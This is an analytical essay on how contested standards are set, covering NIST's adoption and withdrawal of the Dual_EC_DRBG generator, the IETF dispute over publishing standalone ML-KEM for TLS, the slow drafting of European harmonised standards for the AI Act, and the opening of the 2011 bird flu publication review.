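Encryption standards sometimes involve a participant whose most relevant knowledge is secret, whereas every delegate in the Office Open XML dispute could read the specification, though few had time to finish it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects the government's classified communications and breaks other countries' codes. Its mathematicians may know that an encryption method is weak, or stronger than outsiders fear, and secrecy laws may stop them from saying so. The agency has played a part in two disputes over standards that outsiders could comment on. One was about a random number generator, and the other is about protecting internet traffic from quantum computers.

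### A generator with two unexplained constants

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable. Computers usually produce them with a formula that turns a secret number into a long, random-looking sequence. Anyone who can predict the sequence can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a formula of this kind that came from the NSA. In the mid-2000s, NIST, ISO and Accredited Standards Committee X9, an ANSI-accredited body for the financial industry, all adopted it. It uses two published constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, but nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number, s, and does two things in each round:

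- It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result.
- It multiplies P by s and uses the result to set the next secret number.

An outsider who sees the output knows most of sQ but cannot find s, and so cannot calculate sP. But suppose whoever chose the constants started with Q and a private number d, then set P = dQ. Then sP = d(sQ), so that person can multiply sQ by d to get the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of sQ from each output, so finding sQ requires trying only about 65,000 possibilities.

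A number d that links P and Q always exists, but nobody can tell from the constants alone whether anyone knows it. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving the constants from a public formula that left them no choice. In 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a consultant working on the draft where Q had come from. The consultant replied that the NSA had rejected generating it openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. NIST later released emails and meeting notes from the committee's work.

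In 2006, academic cryptographers told NIST that the generator's output was not quite random because it left out too few bits. NIST approved the generator that year anyway. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference. They did not accuse NIST of planting it, and said they did not know whether the designer had been aware of it. The standard let users generate their own constants, but products that needed federal certification had to use the ones supplied.

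NIST kept the generator for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, to describe a secret program to influence encryption standards and weaken products. NIST then advised the public to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened its guidance for comment (Kelsey, 2015). It removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014. Nobody has published d, so the evidence that the NSA knew it remains circumstantial, though strong. In 2015, the agency's research director, Michael Wertheimer, called its failure to drop support for the generator after the 2007 warning "regrettable", but he did not admit to a trapdoor.

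### What NIST's reviewers found

NIST asked an outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT), to review how it developed encryption standards. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) drew on individual assessments by a panel of experts. According to NIST, the experts identified "shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had allowed the generator into the standard despite known concerns about its security. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) summarized the main causes as NIST's lack of expertise in some areas of cryptography and its excessive trust in the NSA.

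Ron Rivest, one of the reviewers and a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, thought the direct harm might be small because few people may have used the generator. But in remarks quoted by Threatpost, he wrote that the damage to NIST's credibility was "considerable" and that other standards NIST had developed with the NSA now needed critical review too.

Slides by NIST (2014) show that VCAT recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and involve universities and companies more. In a sentence quoted by The Register (2014), VCAT said NIST may ask for the NSA's advice if it is able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". This is milder than The Register's own report that NIST would have to cut ties with the agency. A complete break would have been difficult because federal law directs NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA.

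NIST (2015) reported to VCAT on its response, and published the final version of its new principles in 2016. They are transparency, openness, balance, integrity, technical merit, usability, global acceptability, continuous improvement, and innovation and intellectual property. Several of these repeat requirements that X9 was already under through ANSI's code, and those requirements had not kept the generator out. The recommendation to hire cryptographers probably mattered more, because public comments are of little use to an agency that cannot judge whether they are right. NIST also chose its next major encryption methods through an open international competition, in which teams of cryptographers proposed designs and tried to break one another's.

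### Why open comment did not stop the generator

Outsiders found the problem and told NIST about it, so openness worked to that extent. But they could show only that somebody might know d. They would have needed the NSA's own records to prove that the agency knew it. In effect, the standards bodies left the burden of proof with the objectors, although the designers could easily have settled the question by generating new constants in public.

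The generator was also easy to tolerate because it was optional, and people tend to put less effort into opposing an option than a requirement. NIST approved three much faster generators alongside it, so many cryptographers presumably expected nobody to choose this one.

ANSI's appeals process might not have helped, because X9 could have considered the concern about the constants and accepted the NSA's assurances without breaking the rules. The generator eventually lost its approval because of a leak. An AI developer would put a standards body in much the same position as NIST if it asked the body to accept, without evidence, that a model is too dangerous to release.

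### Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The second dispute is at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no balance requirement and no formal voting. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of a company or country. The group's chairs decide whether there is "rough consensus". Under the IETF's rules, 51 percent support is not enough and 99 percent is more than enough, but they set no threshold in between.

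Chairs are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting supporters. The group has to address every serious objection, but does not have to satisfy the objector. If one person points out a flaw that nobody can answer, the chairs should not declare consensus, however large the majority. If the group has discussed the objection and has good reasons to go ahead, the chairs can declare consensus even if some people still object.

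A participant who disagrees can complain to the chairs, and then to the area director who supervises the group. The next appeal goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors and approves documents. The final appeal usually goes to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB).

### One lock or two

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. At the start of a connection, the two computers agree on a key, traditionally with a method based on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break that method, and an attacker can record traffic now to decrypt later. ML-KEM, which NIST selected in its competition and standardized in August 2024, is meant to resist quantum computers. It is based on mathematical structures called lattices instead of elliptic curves.

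Most people in the TLS working group agree that using both methods together is best for now. An attacker then has to break both to read the traffic. The IESG approved this combination, known as a hybrid, as a proposed standard. The dispute is about a separate document on how to use ML-KEM alone.

Supporters of the separate document say it recommends nothing. Huitema (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a thread on a public cryptography mailing list, pointed out that it would be informational, not a standard. The official registry of TLS options would mark the leading hybrid as recommended, but not ML-KEM alone. Dukhovni added in the same thread that the document was meant to give people who had already chosen ML-KEM alone a stable description of how to use it. Some products already support ML-KEM alone, and supporters argue that one method is simpler to build and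 maintain than two. Publishing the document would also let the IETF control the warnings in it.

Opponents see the older method as a safeguard that adds little burden. Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed the elliptic curve used in the leading hybrid, argued in the *WG Last Call* (2026) discussion that dropping the older method removes existing protection. He is partly concerned about bugs in new software, which attackers could exploit without a quantum computer. Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, warned that readers would treat any IETF publication as an endorsement, regardless of how the registry listed it. She may well be right about buyers who check only the document's number, though those buyers could also rely on a vendor's description that carried no warning.

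### Bernstein's appeals

In April 2025, the chairs asked whether the group should adopt the document as a basis for its work, and two weeks later they declared consensus to do so. *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (Bernstein, 2025) asked the area directors to overturn the declaration. One of the three chairs had written the document but had recused herself.

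The responsible area director, Paul Wouters, declined to consider the complaint because of its form. It stated that Bernstein did not consent to the IETF publishing modified versions of his complaints, while IETF rules require contributors to grant such rights. Wouters also objected that Bernstein's email filter asked unknown senders to agree to a possible $250 charge. The IESG (2025) decided that the copyright statement was a valid reason to refuse the complaint, but the filter was not. It acknowledged that Wouters could have disregarded the statement.

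Bernstein appealed again, and the IESG told Wouters to answer the underlying question. Wouters found that of the 30 people who had given an opinion, 23 supported adoption, 6 opposed it and 1 was ambivalent. He also considered the main arguments and concluded that the chairs had been right.

| Date | Decided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Area director | Declined to consider the complaint |
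| October 1, 2025 | IESG | Denied the appeal without ruling on consensus |
| October 31, 2025 | IESG | Asked the area director to rule on consensus |
| November 2025 | Area director | Found rough consensus to adopt |
| January 8, 2026 | IAB | Found no violation of process and took no action |
| Early 2026 | IESG | Declined to overturn the finding of consensus |
| June 30, 2026 | IAB | Denied the appeal but criticized the area director's first account |

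The IAB (2026) based its January ruling largely on the discretion that the rules give to those who hear appeals. In June, it said that Wouters's first description of the responses "did not accurately describe the record", although he had later given a more precise one. After opponents quoted this widely, the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters posted to the mailing list thread. The IAB had not accused him of bad faith or found that consensus was missing.

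Bernstein lost every appeal that was decided, and the adoption ruling looks reasonable on the numbers, since 23 to 6 would easily pass the two-thirds test that ANSI gives as an example. The process was less impressive. Bernstein waited more than six months for an answer to a question he had raised in April, partly because he refused to remove a sentence that the area director could have ignored. The answer came from an official who had defended the chairs' decision the day after they made it. The IESG said that this early reply was meant to save Bernstein time by showing how the official would approach an appeal, but a person with an objection might reasonably want somebody else to judge it.

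### Three last calls

Adoption only starts a working group's formal work on a document. Before sending the document to the IESG, the chairs hold a "last call" to see whether there is consensus to publish, and this document needed three last calls.

In *WG Last Call*, Salowey (2025) announced on behalf of the chairs that the first working group last call had failed. The largest group wanted to publish the text as it was, but a significant number wanted changes, and a few did not want it published at all. The chairs asked for text explaining why users might prefer a hybrid.

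There is no agreed count of the responses to the second working group last call, in February 2026. Andrew Lee, an opponent of the document, wrote that they were 22 to 21 against publication and that the chairs never released the figures. Bernstein also counted 22 objectors, but he acknowledged in the *WG Last Call* discussion that at least one of them supported publication if some text about reusing keys was removed. Another opponent, Nadim Kobeissi, asked the chairs to treat his security concerns as a "blocking objection" and was told that "Rough consensus is not veto-based" (Kobeissi, 2026). This was correct, but it did not answer his concerns.

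Salowey opened the third last call in June by listing what had changed. The group had agreed to recommend the leading hybrid and to prohibit reusing keys between connections. A new computer model supported the security of both options, and three other standards bodies had written that they needed a stable reference. He said the group would drop the document if it did not reach rough consensus this time. Opponents could fairly complain that repeated calls favored supporters, who needed to win only once, though the changes did answer some earlier objections.

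Lee asked readers of the cryptography mailing list to join the working group's discussion before the deadline and oppose publication. He also complained that an NSA employee had used his first message to the group to back the document. Wouters called Lee's request "ballot stuffing" of an organization without a ballot box. Gutmann, a computer scientist, replied to another participant that the IETF does vote, whatever it calls the practice, and that both sides had tried to stack the result.

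IETF chairs can ignore newcomers, which one participant described as the defense against committee packing. This might have stopped the steel companies in Allied Tube, which recruited 230 people to vote at a single meeting. But outsiders have to trust the chairs to decide whose opinion matters. On July 19, the chairs declared rough consensus to publish. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with proven expertise. A European Commission official asked for the numbers and how they were weighed. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no specific threshold defined rough consensus and that the chairs would not release a more detailed analysis.

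Ivezic, a security consultant, considers the decision to publish defensible but faults the chairs for giving a fraction that nobody can check. That seems right. Anyone can recount the emails, but the chairs did not publish their list of experts. Publishing it might have started a new argument about who belonged on it, but opponents could then have appealed against specific choices.

In its *Last Call* (2026), the IESG asked for final comments on *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* by August 13, 2026. Melnikov (2026), a volunteer security reviewer, judged the document ready but noted that he was not a cryptographer and that assessing consensus was not his job. It was still a draft in September, when its author, Connolly (2026), prepared another version. After the working group's decision, publication still depends on the IESG.

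### How to read the NSA's support

Bernstein (2025), in *Complaint to IAB regarding IESG decisions*, accuses the NSA of "trying to buy IETF standardization of weakened cryptography". He argues that companies support standalone ML-KEM because the agency's purchasing rules favor it. A complaint like this could raise the question of dominance under ANSI's code, where dominance includes "superior leverage", but the IETF has no equivalent rule. The chairs answer that demand extends well beyond the US government. The three standards bodies that wrote in are some evidence of that.

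The NSA says publicly that it has confidence in ML-KEM and does not require national security systems to use hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with a second algorithm, because the combination adds complexity. It would have reason to say this if it had tried hard to break ML-KEM and failed, or if it had succeeded and wanted other people to stop using the second algorithm. The mailing list archives cannot show which is true.

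There are better reasons to trust ML-KEM than there were to trust Dual_EC_DRBG. It came out of a public competition, and it has no unexplained constants like P and Q. A backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would have helped only someone who knew d, the secret number relating P and Q, whereas any country with good mathematicians might discover a flaw in ML-KEM. The NSA would therefore take a considerable risk by promoting a method it knew to be breakable and then using it for American secrets, although it could add other protections to its own systems.

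A hybrid reduces the need to guess what the NSA knows, because traffic stays private as long as either method remains secure. Publicly generated constants would have done the same for Dual_EC_DRBG. The IETF has in effect recommended the hybrid, which requires less trust, while preparing to document the non-hybrid design for people who want it.

Jacob Appelbaum, a security researcher, observed that ML-KEM sends raw output from the random number generator to the computer at the other end of a connection, which an attacker would need to exploit a trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG. Someone on the cryptography mailing list argued in reply that TLS already exposes random data elsewhere, so using ML-KEM alone creates no new leak. The chairs still had a warning added to the draft, with a citation to research on Dual_EC_DRBG.

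By December 2026, organizations other than the NSA also held undisclosed information about encryption. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how US agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use, but did not say which. The security firm Latacora, in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), thinks the news probably concerns common elliptic curves, including the one in the recommended hybrid. If so, the elliptic-curve part of the hybrid may be weaker than the working group assumed in July. But Latacora also considers a new Anthropic paper on attacking lattice problems impressive, though not a practical threat to ML-KEM, and further progress of that kind would be a reason to keep both algorithms in the hybrid.

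## European standards for the AI Act: consensus against a deadline

The IETF working group could hold a third last call on ML-KEM because no law depended on the result. The committee that writes European standards for AI has had legal deadlines since 2023 and missed the first two. In October 2025, its parent organizations shortened its procedure to save time.

### How the AI Act relies on standards

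The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk and places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI safety components in medical devices. Many of these duties are worded generally. The maker of a hiring program must examine the program's training data for possible bias and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify which tests to run or how many errors are too many.

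Harmonised standards are supposed to supply those details. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests them from three recognized standards bodies. CEN covers most products, CENELEC covers electrical ones, and ETSI covers telecommunications. The Commission described the system in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Once a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into law and left the technical details to standards bodies.

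A company may ignore the standards and prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities without the presumption. Some makers of biometric systems have a further incentive to apply harmonised standards fully, because they can then assess their own products rather than having to use an outside assessor.

This method was designed for product safety, and the AI Act extends it to fundamental rights. A critic quoted by Euronews (2025) called it "deeply problematic" to delegate such policy to a private body. A committee that chooses a bias test for hiring software is partly deciding what counts as unfair treatment, which is a political question as well as a technical one. But standards bodies have expertise that legislators lack, and they can update a standard more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

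The work under way does not cover frontier AI. The Act would also allow a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models that meet harmonised standards, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet requested such standards. The briefing instead refers developers to a Code of Practice that does not carry the presumption. A company deciding whether to withhold a frontier model therefore has no harmonised standard to follow.

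### A committee of national delegations

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. Its members are national standards bodies, as they are at ISO. Each country's body gathers companies, universities and other interested groups in a national committee to agree on a position. The body then sends a delegation to JTC 21's plenary meetings and nominates experts to the working groups that write the drafts. A company with offices in several countries can therefore take part in several national committees.

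A draft normally goes from a working group to a stage called the enquiry, in which the national bodies vote and submit comments. The committee revises the text in response, and the national bodies then vote formally on the result. Larger countries' votes carry more weight.

European groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests take part without belonging to a national delegation. EU law provides for these groups, which are known as Annex III organizations after the part of the regulation that describes them. They can comment on drafts, and Commission officials attend as observers, but only the national bodies vote.

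### Two missed deadlines and a postponement

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The table shows what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | JTC 21 misses the original deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | JTC 21 misses the second deadline |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten the procedure and aim for the end of 2026 |
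| November 2025 | The Commission proposes amendments to the AI Act |
| Mid-2026 | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postpone the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | CEN and CENELEC publish the first harmonised standard for the Act |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

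The first deadline was unrealistic. It gave the committee 23 months, but the Commission has since estimated that a European standard takes six years on average. The committee also had to start before legislators had settled the text the standards were meant to explain.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. Without standards, companies would have had to comply with general requirements and guess how authorities would interpret them. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time.

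Legislators delayed the AI Act partly because JTC 21's work was late, so a private committee influenced the law's timing without any formal power to do so. There is no sign that anyone in the committee slowed the work on purpose. But a company that wanted to delay its duties under the Act would have had a reason to prolong arguments over a draft, and consensus procedures offer many opportunities to do that.

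### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC's first step was to free up the committee's time. On September 30, 2025, their Technical Board, which oversees the whole program of standards, decided to postpone proposals for new AI projects, while acknowledging that some of them met market needs. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), one of the Annex III organizations, reported the decision in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025).

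Two weeks later, CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures that they themselves called exceptional. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". Second, if the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

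The drafting group takes the detailed choices away from the larger working groups. An expert who spent two years arguing for a stricter bias test could find that a few colleagues had dropped it, and could then object only in the last round of comments. Choosing people who are already active makes sense if speed is the aim, because they already know the subject. But their employers are also likely to be those that can pay for that much time. Hamilton found a similar pattern in ASTM's drafting groups.

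Skipping the formal vote also delays corrections. Normally, the committee uses comments from the enquiry to improve the draft before the formal vote. Under the October decision, if a draft passes the enquiry and skips that vote, JTC 21 will address the comments in the next version of the standard. A national body could therefore approve a draft, point out a serious error in one clause and see CEN and CENELEC publish the clause unchanged. Its only way to force a correction before publication would be to vote against the whole draft and persuade enough others to do the same.

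The European shortcut departs from consensus because the committee would consider some objections only after publication. At ISO in 2008, countries had to judge hundreds of changes to Office Open XML without seeing a revised text. Under the European shortcut, countries see the complete text, but their comments cannot change it.

CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary and said they had consulted the Annex III organizations and their institutional partners. They argued that the process remained open because every draft would still go to its working group and then to an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. They also said that JTC 21 had attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards and would start on the next versions immediately after publication.

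The defense is strongest on the enquiry, because the national bodies can still reject a draft. The promise of a quick second version is weaker. If the Commission had cited the first version, companies could rely on it until the revision was finished, and those that had already built their products around it would have a reason to resist changes. The main chance to catch an error that the enquiry had revealed would then be the Commission's review, in which it can refuse to cite a standard but does not rewrite it.

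The shortcut could not have met the original timetable, because its target of late 2026 fell after August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to begin. The case for haste also changed in November 2025, about five weeks after the boards' decision, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. CEN and CENELEC could not be sure that legislators would agree to a delay. Once legislators agreed, companies no longer needed the standards by the end of 2026, though they still needed time to prepare for December 2027. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported an expectation that the package would not significantly affect JTC 21's work.

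By October 21, 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management systems for organizations that provide AI. The others were still in development. The published standard is little evidence of whether the drafting group succeeded, because its draft was probably not one of the six. In October 2025 it was within weeks of its enquiry, while those six were among the most delayed. It also covers how a company organizes its work, such as its procedures for testing and record-keeping, which is a familiar subject for standards bodies and probably less contentious than what counts as acceptable bias.

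### Who writes the drafts

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its participants, so outsiders have had to compile their own. The best-known attempt is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It drew on social media, public documents and interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. It identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies, while 9 percent, or about 13 people, came from civil society.

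Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google, were pushing for "permissive, light-weight standards" that could hollow out the Act. The count supports only part of this, because it indicates that corporate experts outnumber civil society by about six to one, but not what they argued for or whether they won. The method may also have skewed the figures, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work online and civil servants may not mention theirs.

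Consultants also complicate the count, because an independent consultant might be working for a technology company, a public agency or no particular client. ANSI therefore classifies consultants by who pays for their participation. If all the company staff and consultants in the European count belonged to one producer category, that category would exceed even ANSI's looser limit, which bars a majority, but it might not if many of the consultants had clients of other kinds.

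A headcount also measures influence over drafting better than influence over votes. National bodies decide whether a draft passes, and their votes are weighted by country size, regardless of how many experts each country has in the working group. But a national body that has not followed the work closely may be reluctant to reject a long technical text. The October measures removed one of the two votes and gave the writing to fewer people, which probably made the drafters more important.

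CEN and CENELEC have tried to widen participation. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, which has run workshops and surveys and issues a regular newsletter. These efforts help people who do not know how to join or follow the work, but they do not fund staff. A trade union or human rights group with one policy officer for technology cannot follow half a dozen drafts as closely as a company with a standards department.

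### How much the Commission steers the work

Like companies, the Commission has unusual influence in JTC 21. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered there as observers and counsellors, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises compliance with the Act. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law and identify problems that would later prevent a standard from being cited. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission said its representatives do not draft standards and it has no power to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

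In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge, two political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, study how the EU tries to control the private bodies to which it has delegated rule-making. They write that the Commission, "by its own admission", has intervened in exceptional ways by taking an active part in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. Their evidence includes policy documents, observations at conferences and ten research interviews. Most of the people they talked to would speak only off the record, so readers cannot check some of the claims against a named source.

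The two accounts can be reconciled. An official who drafts none of the text can still determine its content by warning the working group that the Commission would not cite the standard otherwise. Experts would be unwise to ignore that warning, since citation is the main reason for writing a harmonised standard. In ANSI's terms, an observer without a vote could have "superior leverage".

Hennessy and Mügge explain that the Commission has more control over CEN and CENELEC than over international bodies because the EU gives them the authority to write harmonised standards and can attach conditions to it or take it away. ISO and the IEC do not get their authority from the EU, so the Commission has to rely more on persuasion and support. It has a reason to try to influence international standards because European committees often build on them.

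They mainly warn that using these powers could damage the legitimacy of European standards. Companies and experts who give their time expecting to settle questions by consensus may lose interest if officials decide the difficult ones. Corporate Europe Observatory has almost the opposite concern, that public authorities have handed over too much. The disagreement is partly about where legitimacy should come from. For a standard on smoke density, agreement among people who know and use the product may be enough. When a standard defines discrimination, an official who answers to elected politicians has a better claim to a say than a consultant whose clients are unknown. If the Commission intervenes, it should do so on the record, because otherwise neither voters nor committee members can hold it responsible.

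### Two court rulings on the status of harmonised standards

Demands for more openness rest largely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose after stone used under the floors of a Dublin building caused cracks. The contractor, James Elliott, sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt. The contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body.

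The Court of Justice said it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It reasoned that the Commission requests such standards, monitors their development in detail and decides whether to publish the reference. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory, and it left Irish courts free to judge the contract under Irish law.

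The Commission responded by tightening its supervision. It revised its template for standardisation requests, wrote guidance for officials who check standards, and moved citations of standards to the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. These changes do more to improve the review of finished standards than to open up the committee's discussions.

In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two nonprofit organizations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright and the commercial harm that free copies would cause, and a lower EU court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that decision, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should be able to read rules that have legal consequences.

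The 2024 ruling covered finished standards that the Commission had approved. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. A reader can therefore obtain the final rule on bias testing but may be unable to learn who proposed it or what alternatives the committee rejected.

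### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Commission that JTC 21 had no public minutes or list of participants. The Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is one of the WTO's principles for standards and part of a code of conduct that JTC 21's participants hear about at the start of every meeting. This answer was weak because a body can satisfy the WTO principle without naming anyone on the committee.

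In May 2025, the group formally asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. The group could have requested a review of this answer but did not. Even if the answer was accurate, it was strange, because the Commission had officials in the meetings. EU access rules apply only to documents that an institution holds, so the Commission can avoid disclosing a committee's records by never collecting them.

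By then, the group had already complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that the Commission plays a central role in producing them, and that the process must therefore satisfy the rule of law. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups:

- Publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
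- Publish the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups.
- Improve the balance between commercial and social interests.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Her office inspected the Commission's files, including documents from the standards bodies. In April 2026 she wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

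The European Ombudsman decided the case on November 25, 2026 and announced the result two days later. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, was working to increase civil society participation, and subjected standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them.

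The finding about review probably rests mostly on the Commission's plans and its work on drafts, because only one of the standards had been published by then. A better test will come when JTC 21 delivers a standard on a disputed subject such as bias. If a national body pointed out an error during the enquiry and it remains because of the shortcut, the Commission will have to choose between citing a flawed text and causing another delay.

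Anjinho nonetheless stressed that transparency matters in designing any measure that is key to carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made several suggestions. The headline of the European Ombudsman's announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasized this request over the finding in the Commission's favor.

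The outcome is limited partly because CEN and CENELEC are private, so the Ombudsman could examine only what the Commission did about them. Her suggestions bind neither the Commission nor the standards bodies. Of the complainant's demands, publishing affiliations seems the easiest to defend. Experts may speak more freely if nobody publishes their remarks, but this is a much weaker argument for hiding which company or client they work for than for keeping detailed minutes confidential.

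### The proposal to shorten standard-setting

Seven weeks before the Ombudsman's decision, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardization for all sectors. The Commission estimates that it would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main changes. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and companies could use interim documents to support a claim of compliance while committees finished the full standard. Other standards organizations could contribute when the need was urgent or highly specialized.

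The proposal also clarifies when the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules for cases where suitable standards are not available. This would reduce the harm a deadlocked committee could do. It would also change bargaining inside committees, because members who expected to dislike the Commission's version would have a reason to compromise, while those who expected to prefer it could hold out. Common specifications do not need consensus among the interested parties, so their legitimacy has to come from the Commission's public authority.

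Other parts of the proposal respond to complaints about access. European and national standards bodies would have stronger obligations to ensure that small companies, civil society, universities and public authorities can take part effectively, and would face new transparency and accountability requirements. The proposal would also write the Court's ruling on access into legislation through free repositories. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that an Expert Centre on European Standardisation would provide "strategic steering".

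Early reactions were favorable in principle. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes openness in computing. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business associations, supported the objectives but called for stronger representation of small companies. The proposal's two aims are in tension, because each additional group that takes part effectively will bring objections that somebody has to answer. Funding and earlier involvement could help, but a tight deadline favors participants who can assign staff to the work full-time.

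The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and both can amend it. Even a four-year process starting with the Commission's request in May 2023 would not have delivered the standards until May 2027, two years after the original deadline, though seven months before the postponed duties begin.

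## How decisions to withhold dangerous knowledge have been made

The European committee on AI standards could miss two deadlines and keep working on its drafts, but people who must decide whether to publish a dangerous finding often have only weeks and may be unable to show outsiders the evidence. The best-documented committee decision of this kind concerns two scientific papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012. In 2026, AI companies and the US government made several similar decisions with much less procedure.

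### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had infected few people but killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread from person to person. Two research groups with US government funding then altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

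The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers before publication. It has 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and scientific publishing, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, and 15 federal agencies take part without a vote. Voting members are chosen for their expertise, whereas ANSI's categories are meant to represent different interests.

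*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the board had no legal authority over publication and could only make recommendations. In late 2011, it voted unanimously to recommend that the journals publish the papers only after removing the details needed to repeat the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research, agreed, and both journals held the papers back.

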